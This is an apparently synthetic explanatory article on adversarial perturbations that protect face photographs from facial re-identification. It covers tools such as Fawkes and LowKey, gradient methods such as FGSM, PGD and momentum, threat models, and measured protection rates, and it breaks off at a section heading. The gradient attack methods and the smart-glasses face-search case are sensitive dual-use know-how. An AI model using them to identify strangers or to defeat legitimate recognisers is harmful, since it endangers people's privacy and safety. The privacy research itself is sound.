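# Adversarial perturbations as a privacy defence against facial re-identification

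## Face search and what a protected photograph is meant to prevent

An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an image's pixels that causes a neural network to produce a wrong output, while people notice little or nothing. Since 2020, researchers have released tools that add such perturbations to people's photographs of their own faces before they post them online. The aim is to prevent re-identification, which is the matching of an unnamed face to other photographs of the same person and, through those, to a name.

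In September 2026, a maker of prank videos noticed a man shopping with his partner in a Walmart, photographed his face with a phone and ran the picture through a face-recognition site. Wilkins (2026), in *Influencers Are Using Meta's AI-Glasses to Film Manipulative Feel-Good Slop of People*, reports that the search turned up the man's social media accounts, which showed that he wrote novels. The video maker then greeted him by his first name and pretended to love his book, filming through Meta's camera glasses. People who make such clips may stage them, as Tech Times UK's *Meta AI Glasses Turn a Stranger's Face Into Viral Content* (2026) points out, but the search itself needs no staging. Two Harvard students had earlier connected the same brand of glasses to PimEyes, a public face-search engine. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* describes how their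 system went from a face to a name, a phone number and a home address. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab reports that they tried it around campus.

### From a photograph to a match

The operator of a face recognition system holds a gallery of stored photographs and knows either who is in each one or which page it came from. *Protego* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a protection tool, models a face search engine whose gallery is scraped from the web and pairs each face with a snapshot of its source page. The photograph the operator wants to identify is called the probe. In the Walmart case, the phone picture was the probe, and the gallery presumably included pictures from the man's accounts.

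Before recognition software compares two photographs, it aligns the face in each. A detector finds the face and estimates the positions of five landmarks: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then calculates the rotation, uniform scaling and shift that bring those points as close as possible to fixed positions in a standard template. It applies that transformation to the photograph and crops the result to a small square, often 112 by 112 pixels. Deployed systems generally work this way, according to *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026). These steps make up the front end, and after them a tilted face in the corner of a holiday picture and a passport-style portrait are both upright and about the same size. The same steps also rotate and shrink any perturbation a person has added to the photograph.

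The recogniser, a neural network, then turns the cropped face into an embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Its developers train it on millions of labelled faces so that photographs of one person get similar lists and photographs of different people get dissimilar ones. *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition by Wenger, Shan and colleagues, reports that many companies and agencies buy or license a finished recogniser instead of training their own. The man in the Walmart need not have appeared in the training data, because the recogniser has learned how to compare faces in general and the gallery supplies the particular people. *A Survey on Facial Image Privacy Preservation in Cloud-Based Services* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this the open-set case and describes it as the usual one in practice.

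The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the embeddings' lengths. The score is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Some papers use squared distance instead. For embeddings scaled to length one, both measures rank a gallery in the same order, since ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

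The operator declares a match when a score exceeds a threshold, which is chosen by scoring pairs of photographs of different people. Parlayıcı and colleagues, for instance, took 500 face photographs, scored all 124,750 pairs, and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of the pairs exceeded. That 1% is the false accept rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the operator wrongly accepts as matches. On aligned faces, the threshold was 0.179 for one recogniser and 0.467 for another, so a score of 0.30 would count as a match with the first but not with the second.

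Here is an example with invented numbers. A user (the person who perturbs photographs to avoid identification) has a holiday picture in the gallery, and a stranger's snapshot of the user scores 0.62 against it. The threshold is 0.30, so the operator has a match. If the user had perturbed the holiday picture before posting it, and the same snapshot scored only 0.18, the operator would see no match. The user's only protection is that 0.12 margin below the threshold, and an operator who lowers the threshold to 0.15 gets the match back, along with more false ones. If the gallery also holds an unperturbed picture of the user that scores 0.58, perturbing the first picture hardly helps, because the operator can still match the snapshot to the second.

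The threshold matters most in one-to-one verification, where the software checks a single claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. In face search, which is one-to-many, the software compares the probe with the whole gallery. A false accept rate of 1% may be tolerable for one comparison, but in a gallery with photographs of a million strangers, it would wrongly match about 10,000 of them. Search engines therefore need either to use a much stricter threshold or, as in the model that Wang and colleagues use, to return the K entries with the highest cosine similarity and leave the judgement to the searcher.

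Researchers score such searches by rank. At rank-1, the operator succeeds only if the top result shows the right person; at rank-50, that person can appear anywhere in the top fifty. Rank-50 is the harder test for the user, and arguably the more realistic one for the Walmart case, because a stranger who has just seen the user can scroll through fifty faces and pick out the right one. A picture can also score below the match threshold and still rank first. In the invented example, a score of 0.18 would come first in a gallery of twenty people if nobody else scored above 0.10. In a gallery of millions, thousands of strangers would score higher, pushing the perturbed picture far down the list.

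### Which photograph carries the perturbation

The user can perturb the photographs that will end up in the gallery. Fawkes, a free program from 2020, and LowKey, a web tool from 2021, were built to do this. Fawkes's developers call the perturbation a cloak. The later probe is clean because the user has no control over it. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a picture taken by a stalker, a security camera or the police. Once the operator has scraped a photograph, the user can no longer change the perturbation in it, but the operator can switch to a different recogniser at any time, even ten years later.

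(Readers who go to that paper will find the roles named the other way round. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the user the attacker and the operator the defender, and they speak of "poisoning" a model's training data. In their main experiments, however, the recogniser is already trained and fixed, and the name comes from whichever stored photograph lies nearest to the probe. The "training data" there is a gallery.)

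Alternatively, the user can perturb the probe while the gallery stays clean. *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) considers someone who shares a photograph on social media, where an unauthorised application tries to find out who is in it by comparing it with pictures it already has. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that the user has the advantage in this case, because the operator has to commit to a defence first and the user can then adapt to it.

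The argument that the user acts last fits a face altered at the moment of recognition, for example with patterned glasses worn in front of a camera, better than it fits a posted photograph. An application that has saved the photograph can try it again on next year's recogniser, and by then the user is once more unable to change it. The user therefore acts last only if nobody keeps the picture. Wenger and colleagues add that operators often put the photographs they identify into the gallery.

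The search photograph and the gallery photographs can both carry perturbations, for instance when someone downloads a protected photograph and uses it to search for more. Wang and colleagues found that this defeats methods that otherwise work, because those methods push all of a person's photographs away from the true embedding to roughly the same place, where they match one another. *Protego* is designed to scatter them instead. A test with 20 celebrities as users measured recall, meaning the share of correct entries when the search returns as many results as the person has photographs in the gallery. Recall was 71.68% without protection. With *Protego*, it fell to 1.05% or less when only one side was perturbed and to 18.09% when both were.

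A separate line of work alters pictures so that a recogniser trained on them does badly on clean faces. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that take effect during training from those that take effect later, when a trained recogniser processes the image. The first kind does not hinder an operator with a licensed recogniser, because its training is already finished.

### The privacy goals

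One goal is to prevent a face search operator from enrolling a person's true features. The operator may have the photograph and even the right name, but the embedding stored with that name is far from the embeddings of clean photographs of the person.

Another goal is to stop anyone linking photographs across sites. Such linking can do harm even if the search doesn't reveal the person's name. A pseudonymous dating profile and a staff page at work are each harmless to their owner until a search links them. Wang and colleagues describe a person's "digital footprint", which includes social media activity, private photographs and news reports. Matches between two perturbed photographs matter most for this goal, because the user may have posted both pictures.

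The goal in the Walmart case, preventing a person from being named from a snapshot, requires the most complete protection of the gallery. The operator can name the user from a single unprotected picture with a name attached, so protection has to work for every photograph of the user in the gallery, including any that friends or institutions posted. When Parlayıcı and colleagues tested protection against a gallery of other photographs of each person, they counted a success only if none of those photographs matched.

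A perturbed photograph should still look like the user to the user's friends. It will also look like the user to a stranger who comes across it without using face search, and a caption with a name in it will still identify the user. The defence is not meant to prevent either. *FoggySight* (2020), which describes another gallery-perturbing scheme, says that it aims to keep photographs useful to people and leaves concealment from human viewers to other techniques. Those techniques belong to the wider field of face de-identification, in which *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) includes blurring, pixelation and replacing the face with a synthetic one.

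### Dodging and impersonation

Write f for the recogniser, x for the user's photograph, δ for the perturbation and τ for the threshold. Let y be another photograph of the user and t a photograph of some chosen other person. Then

dodging succeeds when cos(f(x + δ), f(y)) < τ

impersonation succeeds when cos(f(x + δ), f(t)) > τ

A perturbed photograph can succeed at impersonation and still fail at dodging. With a threshold of 0.30, it might score 0.41 against the chosen person and 0.33 against the user (invented numbers again), giving the operator two matches, one of them correct. All the privacy goals above require dodging, so a high success rate for impersonation is weaker evidence of privacy than it seems.

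Yang and colleagues steer the perturbed photograph towards a set of target faces because they worry that a photograph moved only away from the user may land near a real stranger, whom the operator will then name. The target faces belong to people who have agreed to their use, or to nobody. The protection succeeds if the perturbed photograph is closer to at least one target picture than to any gallery picture of the user. This only prevents the user from being the top match (rank-1). They could still come second, and a rank-50 search would then find them. Wei and colleagues set a stricter criterion for de-identification, under which the altered image should match neither the original person nor anyone else.

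Papers usually report a protection rate, the share of trials in which the operator fails to identify the user, but they define failure differently. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues count a failure when the top-ranked match for a clean probe has the wrong name. Parlayıcı and colleagues count one when the score falls below the threshold or the detector finds no face.

### What each side knows

Most protection tools are designed on the assumption that the operator processes faces in bulk and has no special interest in the user. Wenger and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and note that someone set on recognising one particular person has easier means than a general search system. A bulk operator may be oblivious, running ordinary recognition without knowing that some photographs carry perturbations. Even an oblivious operator installs better recognisers over time, for reasons unrelated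 to the user.

A scheme-aware operator knows the protection method or can run it. An operator who can run it doesn't need to read the code, and can instead put ordinary photographs through the tool and compare them with the perturbed versions. Such access is hard to deny when a tool is meant for the general public. Anyone can download Fawkes, and LowKey accepts uploads through a website. A tool could in principle add secret randomness for each user, so that what an operator learned from one person's pictures would not apply to another's, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues wrote in 2021 that existing tools did not do this and that designing one that did was an open problem.

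A user with white-box knowledge has the operator's recogniser, including its parameters, and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the score. Seven of the 30 proposals that Wenger and colleagues catalogued assumed this, which they consider often unrealistic. The user usually knows much less. With black-box knowledge, the user lacks the recogniser but may be able to submit pictures and see the results. Yang and colleagues assume that the user can neither query the recogniser nor see the gallery. The user then works on a surrogate, a recogniser that anyone can inspect, and uses the photograph itself in place of the unseen gallery pictures. This approach relies on transfer, meaning that what fools the surrogate also fools the operator's recogniser. In most cases the user will never find out whether it did.

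## How the noise is computed

Making a perturbation is an optimisation problem. The user searches among small changes to the photograph for the one that moves its embedding furthest, using a surrogate to score each candidate. The technique comes from research on image classifiers, which are networks that label pictures as, for example, "dog" or "bus". In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too faint for people to see could make classifiers give wrong labels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) recounts that the same altered picture often also misled classifiers with a different architecture or different training data. For about a decade, researchers mostly treated this as a security threat. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that applies the same mathematics to protect pictures on behalf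 of their owners.

### The objective and the budget

With f, x and δ as before, the user wants to

maximise D(f(x + δ), f(x)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state the problem in this form in *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*. D is a distance between embeddings, such as one minus their cosine similarity, ε is the budget, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation.

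The size of the noise is usually measured by the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. An image file stores the red, green and blue values of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and recognition software typically rescales them to run from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets each value rise or fall by up to eight levels. An alternative is to limit the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which restricts the total change but lets a few pixels change a lot.

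The calculation uses the original photograph in place of the unseen gallery pictures. Yang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a recogniser gives similar embeddings to all photographs of one person, so a perturbation that moves the embedding away from one should move it away from the rest. This is only approximately true, because a gallery picture taken in different light may lie in the direction in which the perturbation pushes the embedding. A user with several photographs of themselves could reduce this risk by computing a perturbation that moves away from the average embedding of those photographs.

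The targeted version moves the embedding towards t, a photograph of another person:

minimise D(f(x + δ), f(t)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This favours impersonation, which does not guarantee dodging. Yang and colleagues instead minimise D(f(x + δ), f(t)) − D(f(x + δ), f(x)), which gets smaller as f(x + δ) moves closer to the target f(t) or further from the original f(x). Of the public tools, Fawkes uses a target and LowKey does not.

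### One signed step

A recogniser is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, so calculus can give how fast its output changes with any input. The user keeps the network fixed and adjusts the photograph, whereas training adjusts the network's internal numbers. Both use backpropagation, which here computes the gradient, a set of numbers giving how fast the distance would grow if each colour value in the image rose slightly. An aligned face of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 colour values, and a single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for all of them.

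Goodfellow and colleagues turned the gradient into a perturbation in one step. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is

δ = ε · sign(∇J(x))

where J is the quantity to increase and ∇J(x) is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction: +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. If raising a value would increase J, the method raises it by the full ε; if lowering it would, the method lowers it by the full ε. Under a cap on each value there is no reason to hold back, because budget left unused on one pixel cannot go to another. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method is meant to be fast and makes no attempt to find the smallest perturbation that works.

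Changes this small can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a single unit that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If there are n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, a signed perturbation changes the sum by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels although no pixel changes by more than ε. If n is 37,632, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 8/255, the sum changes by about 11.8. Noise of the same strength with randomly chosen signs would typically change it by only about 0.06, because most of the contributions cancel. This is why computed noise can affect a recogniser far more than grain or static that looks much the same.

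For a linear model, the signed step is the best perturbation under the cap. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With a cap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A face recogniser is far from linear, so the gradient at the original photograph is reliable only for small changes.

### Repeated steps and the random start

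The obvious remedy is to take a short step, recompute the gradient at the new position and step again. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this and, after every step, brings the perturbation back within the budget:

δₖ₊₁ = clip(δₖ + α · sign(∇J(x + δₖ)), −ε, ε)

Here α is the step size and k is the step number. The clip is the projection, which sets any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε. The software also keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so the result is still a valid image. The usual reference for PGD is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which used the perturbed images to train networks to resist them.

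*FDeID-Toolbox* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a software collection for hiding identity in face images, defaults to a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and 20 steps. A pixel that always moved in the same direction would reach the 8/255 limit after four steps. The other sixteen allow the search to reverse the direction of individual pixels as the embedding moves and the gradient changes.

PGD also starts from a random point inside the budget. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) lists this as one of the differences between PGD and the plain repeated signed step, which begins at the original image. The random start is an optional improvement when attacking a classifier, but it is necessary when the search compares a photograph with itself. At δ = 0 the two embeddings are identical and their cosine is at its maximum of 1, so the gradient and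 its sign are zero and the photograph never changes. (In practice, rounding errors may produce a few nonzero signs, which act as an accidental random start.) A tiny random perturbation moves the search away from this maximum, so the gradient is no longer zero. The targeted version doesn't have this problem, since the unaltered photograph is not usually at an extreme of the distance to somebody else's embedding.

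### An example by hand

Take an image of three grey pixels, x = (0.50, 0.30, 0.40), and a recogniser that turns any pixels (p₁, p₂, p₃) into two numbers:

f(p) = (p₁ + p₂ − p₃, 2p₁ − 2p₂ − p₃)

The original embedding is (0.40, 0.00). The budget is 0.10 and the step is 0.05. Both are larger than a real tool would use, because small changes add up to little across only three pixels. J is one minus the cosine between the new embedding and the original.

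Suppose the random start lowers the first pixel by 0.01. The gradient of J is now about (−0.27, +0.26, +0.14), so the signed step lowers the first pixel by 0.05 and raises the other two by 0.05. The signs are the same at the next step. The first pixel would then be 0.11 below its original value, which is over the budget, so the projection brings it back to 0.10 below.

| Stage | Pixels | Embedding | Cosine with the original |
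|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.50, 0.30, 0.40) | (0.40, 0.00) | 1.000 |
| Random start | (0.49, 0.30, 0.40) | (0.39, −0.02) | 0.999 |
| One step | (0.44, 0.35, 0.45) | (0.34, −0.27) | 0.783 |
| Two steps | (0.40, 0.40, 0.50) | (0.30, −0.50) | 0.514 |

Brightening all three pixels by 0.10 uses the same budget but gives an embedding of (0.50, −0.10) and a cosine of 0.981, so the pattern of the change matters much more here than its size.

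The result also depends on the starting point. If the random start had raised the first pixel by 0.01 instead, the search would have gone the opposite way and finished after two steps at a cosine of 0.707, with no signed step leading back to the better solution. A user can guard against this by running the search from several random starts and keeping the best result.

### Momentum

A search that follows the surrogate's gradient very closely can exploit quirks that the operator's recogniser doesn't share. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) measured this on classifiers of everyday images in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. They computed perturbations on one network, Inception v3, and tested them on another, Inception v4. One signed step fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of images and Inception v4 on 28.2%. Repeated steps fooled Inception v3 on every image but Inception v4 on only 22.8%.

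Their remedy, MI-FGSM, steps in a direction accumulated over all the gradients so far:

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇J(xₖ) / ‖∇J(xₖ)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁)

The method divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values so that every step has a comparable influence, because the gradient's size varies widely from one step to the next. The decay factor μ sets how much of the past gradients to keep. At 0 the method is the ordinary repeated step, and at 1 it keeps all past gradients at full weight. If μ is 1 and a pixel's normalised gradients over three steps are +0.4, +0.3 and −0.2 (on an arbitrary scale), the running total is +0.5, so the pixel's value keeps rising even though the latest gradient is negative. Momentum therefore favours directions that persist over ones that keep changing. With it, Dong and colleagues still fooled Inception v3 every time and raised the success rate on Inception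 v4 to 48.8%.

The method starts from the unaltered image and sets the step size α to the budget ε divided by the number of steps, so the perturbation cannot exceed the budget and needs no projection. If the method is adapted to compare a photograph with itself, it needs a random start, because otherwise the first update divides zero by zero.

### Several surrogates and random transformations

Averaging over several surrogates is another way to avoid depending on one network's quirks. With K of them, the user maximises

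(1/K) · Σₖ D(fₖ(x + δ), fₖ(x))

where k now numbers the surrogates. A perturbation that works on all of them is more likely to exploit something that recognisers have in common. Dong and colleagues got their best results by averaging the classifiers' raw scores for each label before computing the loss. That isn't possible with face embeddings from independently trained recognisers, because the seventeenth number in one network's list has nothing to do with the seventeenth in another's. Each network needs its own distance, and the user averages those. Sanchez-Matilla, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting vulnerabilities of deep neural networks for privacy protection*, instead pick a classifier at random during the repeated steps, which avoids the cost of running every network each time.

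Averaging can also cover what happens to the photograph after it leaves the user. Somebody will resize, crop or recompress it, and a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values may not survive. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced expectation over transformation for this purpose. For faces, the objective becomes

maximise E[D(f(T(x + δ)), f(x))]

where T is a transformation drawn at random from a chosen set, such as small rotations, changes of scale and blurs, and E stands for the average over the draws. The exact average is out of reach, so at every step the software draws a handful of transformations, computes the gradient through each one back to the original pixels, and steps in the average direction. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a library for testing classifiers, implements this as a wrapper that averages a network's outputs and gradients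 over a set number of random transformations. A tool can include the front end's face alignment among them.

The perturbation gains tolerance only to transformations that resemble those in the set, so the user has to guess what the operator's software will do. Using more surrogates and transformations also takes more computing time. Twenty steps take 20 forward and backward passes with one surrogate, but 800 with four surrogates and ten transformations per step. A perturbation that must work in many conditions is usually less effective in any one of them than noise made for that condition alone, so the user may need a larger budget.

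### Limits based on what people notice

A cap on how much each pixel can change is easy to compute but a poor measure of what people see. A change of 8 levels out of 255 can be invisible in hair but show up as speckle on a smooth cheek. Yang and colleagues found that changes of 12 or 16 levels could leave visible artefacts. They kept the cap but added a penalty for differences between the statistics of a batch of protected images and those of real ones.

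Other methods replace the cap with a measure of visual difference. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images a and b in small windows:

SSIM = [(2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂)] / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)]

The μ terms are the windows' average brightnesses, σₐ² and σ_b² are their variances (a measure of contrast), and σₐ_b is their covariance, which is high when both windows are light and dark in the same places. The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers near zero. The software averages the result over all windows, and identical images score 1. DSSIM turns this into a measure of difference, (1 − SSIM)/2. LPIPS, a newer measure, passes both images through a neural network and compares the network's features at several layers, with weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. Fawkes limits DSSIM, and LowKey uses LPIPS.

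Projecting a perturbation onto a limit of this kind is harder than clipping pixels, so a method can charge for overspending instead:

maximise D(f(x + δ), f(x)) − λ · max(0, DSSIM(x, x + δ) − ρ)

The penalty is zero below the limit ρ and rises above it at a rate set by λ. This lets the search make large changes where they are least visible, although the result may slightly exceed ρ if the gain in distance outweighs the penalty.

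An early method made for faces already worked with a penalty. In 2019, Chatzikyriakidis, Papaioannidis and Pitas published P-FGVM, the penalised fast gradient value method. It extends a repeated step that Mygdalis, Chatzikyriakidis and Pitas (2021), in *Face De-identification for privacy protection*, write as

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ − α · ∇J(xₖ, t), 0, 1)

where J is now the recogniser's loss for a wrong identity t, so that lowering it makes the wrong answer more likely. The step uses the gradient's actual values, a variant that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes from the signed kind, so pixels with little influence barely change. To the loss for the wrong identity, P-FGVM adds what Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, call a "realism" loss, which holds the result close to the original picture. Zhang and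 colleagues class the method as white-box.

A pixel cap controls appearance only loosely. When Wei and colleagues tested PGD and MI-FGSM on a standard set of web photographs, with both methods limited to 8/255, PGD's images had an average SSIM of 0.972 and MI-FGSM's 0.956, which correspond to a DSSIM of 0.014 and 0.022. MI-FGSM's momentum presumably pushes more pixels to the cap. Perceptual measures can also be misleading. In the same tests, blurring the face scored 0.047 on LPIPS, a smaller difference from the original than PGD's 0.053, although people notice a blurred face at once. Wang, Zhang and colleagues object that LPIPS suits images in general, whereas people are unusually sensitive to changes in faces.

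### Fine and coarse noise

Two perturbations with the same budget can also differ in frequency, which is how quickly they vary across the image. High-frequency noise changes sign from one pixel to the next, like a fine checkerboard, while low-frequency noise changes gradually over many pixels.

Shrinking a photograph weakens fine noise more than coarse noise. If neighbouring pixels are changed by +8 and −8 levels, halving the image's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels cancels the changes, whereas a patch twenty pixels wide with +8 throughout keeps nearly all of its strength. JPEG compression also preserves the coarse patch better, because it splits the image into frequency components and generally stores the fine ones less precisely. According to Zhang and colleagues, recompression and face-restoration software erase raw pixel noise, and later methods therefore place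 the perturbation in frequency bands that survive.

Blurring the gradient before taking its sign makes the noise coarser, because neighbouring pixels then tend to move together. TI-DIM, another method in Wei and colleagues' collection, does this with a kernel 15 pixels wide. It also applies a random transformation to the input with a probability of 0.7 at each step. Expectation over transformation can also make the noise coarser, without blurring the gradient. If the set of transformations includes blurring and shrinking, fine noise doesn't help when those are drawn, so the average gradient favours coarser patterns.

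Coarse noise may be easier for people to see than fine noise, because it can look like blotchy skin or uneven lighting, while fine noise looks like grain. SSIM doesn't fully capture this difference. In Wei and colleagues' tests, TI-DIM and MI-FGSM altered the photographs by almost the same total amount, yet TI-DIM's smoother noise scored better (0.974, against 0.956 for MI-FGSM). Within a small window, a gradual change shifts the average brightness but leaves the local pattern mostly intact, so it lowers SSIM only slightly. A photograph could therefore pass an SSIM limit and still look wrong to people.

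## The case that people can protect photographs before posting them

By early 2020, Clearview AI had copied more than three billion photographs from the web without asking the people in them, and had built a tool that lets police identify someone from a photograph of their face. Supporters of perturbing photographs conclude that people cannot wait for the law to protect them. The University of Chicago group that built Fawkes argued on its project page (reproduced in Donestech's *Image "Cloaking" for Personal Privacy*) that regulation would help restrain public companies but have "negligible impact" on private organisations, individuals and other states. In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) write that people otherwise have to choose between keeping their pictures out of public view and posting them at the risk of mass surveillance. Perturbing the pictures before posting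 them is a third option, which people can take immediately and on their own.

Emily Wenger, a doctoral student who co-led the Fawkes project, told UChicago CS, her department's news site, that the tool is "about giving individuals agency," though she did not expect it to end all privacy violations. Her professor, Ben Zhao, was blunter in an August 2020 New York Times article, republished by ABS-CBN News as *this tool could protect your photos from facial recognition*: "Our goal is to make Clearview go away." Neither opposes regulation, and Wenger said in the same article that people need both tools and a privacy law because some operators will always break the law. She gave a second reason in a 2021 MIT Technology Review article, which also appears on Behance as *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies*, saying that what the law permits will always differ from what people want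 and that tools like Fawkes fill the gap.

All this assumes that the tools work. Supporters of this view first relied on figures from the Fawkes and LowKey papers, which cover the facial recognition systems of 2020 and early 2021. Later tests, including those in which Radiya-Dixit and colleagues defeated both tools, overturned several of these figures.

### How Fawkes misleads a classifier

In *Fawkes*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) assume an operator who trains a classifier on scraped photographs with names attached. The operator can use transfer learning, adding a final layer with one output per named person to an existing recogniser and training only that layer. An operator with more resources can train the whole network from scratch. Either way, training divides the space of embeddings into regions and gives each region a name.

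Suppose every photograph of Alice on the web is cloaked. The embeddings of these photographs lie far from those of uncloaked photographs of her, so training puts the region labelled "Alice" in the wrong place. When a street camera later takes an uncloaked picture of her, its embedding falls outside that region, and the classifier identifies her as someone whose region is nearby. The operator gets no warning, because the classifier still recognises Alice in the cloaked photographs.

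The method needs other people enrolled in the classifier, because Alice's true position has to fall within someone else's region. Shan and colleagues measured 68% protection with only two people enrolled and above 99% with more than six.

Ideally the cloak would move the embedding as far as possible from the original. Fawkes instead moves it towards a photograph t of another person:

minimise D(f(x + δ), f(t)) + λ · max(0, DSSIM(x, x + δ) − ρ)

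D is the straight-line distance between embeddings. The target gives the search a definite direction, which makes it faster. It also keeps the resulting embedding among those of ordinary faces. An embedding pushed outwards without limit could end up far from any real face, where an operator could easily spot it. The target person does not have to be in the operator's data.

To pick the target, Fawkes draws K candidates at random from a public set of face photographs and averages each candidate's embeddings into a centre, Cₖ. It then chooses

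T = argmaxₖ minₓ D(f(x), Cₖ)

The inner minimum is the distance from a candidate to the closest of the user's photographs, and the outer maximum selects the candidate for which this distance is largest. In an invented example, three of the user's photographs lie at distances 0.9, 1.4 and 1.5 from one candidate and 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2 from another. The first candidate is further away on average, but Fawkes picks the second because its closest photograph is at 1.1 rather than 0.9. This avoids a target that is already near one of the photographs, since the cloak could move that photograph only a little.

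Fawkes pairs each of the user's photographs with a randomly chosen photograph of the target and computes a separate cloak for each pair. The original experiments used 1,000 steps per cloak. The limit on how much a cloak may alter a photograph, ρ, is a DSSIM of 0.007 (an SSIM of 0.986). Shan and colleagues describe a cloak at this limit as barely visible on a full-size colour picture.

But the reporter who tried the tool for the New York Times looked "ghoulish" in her cloaked pictures, while her three-year-old daughter seemed to have facial hair and her husband a black eye. The team had set the changes as high as possible for her test, so this was not normal use. The choice of target also contributed, because the person least like the user is usually of the opposite sex. Zhao said that women got moustaches and men got extra eyelashes or eye shadow. The team soon updated the software to reduce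 the distortions, which it blamed partly on unusual pictures in the public dataset.

### What Shan and colleagues measured

The laboratory tests used four recognisers, built from two network designs and two collections of face photographs. In each trial, one person from a dataset of public figures played the user. The operator trained a classifier on that person's cloaked photographs and everyone else's clean ones, then used it to try to identify the user in clean photographs. The protection rate was the share of those photographs that the classifier misidentified.

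When the user's surrogate was the same as the operator's recogniser, protection was 100%. When they differed, cloaks made on an ordinary surrogate moved the operator's embeddings only slightly. Shan and colleagues fixed this by training the surrogate further on perturbed pictures (adversarial training). Small pixel changes barely affect a surrogate trained this way, so a cloak that does move its embedding has to change features that other recognisers are more likely to share. With these robust surrogates, protection ranged from 95% to 100% across 32 combinations of surrogate, recogniser and dataset. It was 100% when the operator trained from scratch on a collection of more than 10,000 people.

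The researchers then tried three commercial services. They collected 82 photographs of one co-author, uploaded 50 of them as the named pictures and used the other 32, uncloaked, as probes.

| Service | Protection without a cloak | Cloak from an ordinary surrogate | Cloak from a robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
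| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The middle column shows how much the results depended on the surrogate. The widely repeated claim that Fawkes was 100% effective comes from the last column, which is based on 32 photographs of one person, the co-author. Even if those were a random sample of pictures of the co-author, 32 successes out of 32 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. They provide little evidence of how well the cloak would work for other faces.

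### Clean photographs and decoys

Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, objected that the web already held billions of unmodified photographs, so it was almost certainly too late for a cloaking tool. Zhao replied that other people's photographs do not affect a user's cloak, and that each user's cloaked pictures would eventually outnumber their older ones. His student Shawn Shan advised people with many pictures online to post even more of themselves, all cloaked.

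Zhao is right that the total is irrelevant, but in the team's own measurements it was not enough for cloaked photographs to outnumber clean ones. When more than 15% of a user's photographs in the training data were clean, protection fell below 39%, even though the cloaked ones could still outnumber the clean ones by five to one. Someone with 30 clean photographs online would need to post at least 170 cloaked ones to bring the clean share down to 15%.

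Shan and colleagues therefore proposed a decoy, which they call a Sybil: a second account, under another name, that the user secretly controls. It shows a different face, taken from public pictures, borrowed from a friend or generated by software. Fawkes perturbs the decoy pictures so that their embeddings land close to those of the user's *clean* photographs. The classifier then has two names for the same area, the user's (from the leaked pictures) and the decoy's, and a clean probe is more likely to get the wrong one. (*FoggySight* spreads a similar job across many users.)

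With one decoy account, the protection rate stayed above 87% as long as uncloaked photographs made up less than 31% of the user's pictures, and above 80% even when they made up half. Posting two decoy pictures for each uncloaked photograph, instead of one, raised the rate by 5.5%. These results assume that the user knows the operator's recogniser. When the researchers computed the decoys to work on four candidate recognisers at once, the lower bound on the average rate dropped to 65% over the same range as the 87% figure.

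The decoys also work better against a trained classifier than against a face search. In a search, a decoy ranks first only if it is more similar to the probe than the leaked photograph is, and even then the real match may appear just below it.

### The countermeasures Shan and colleagues tried

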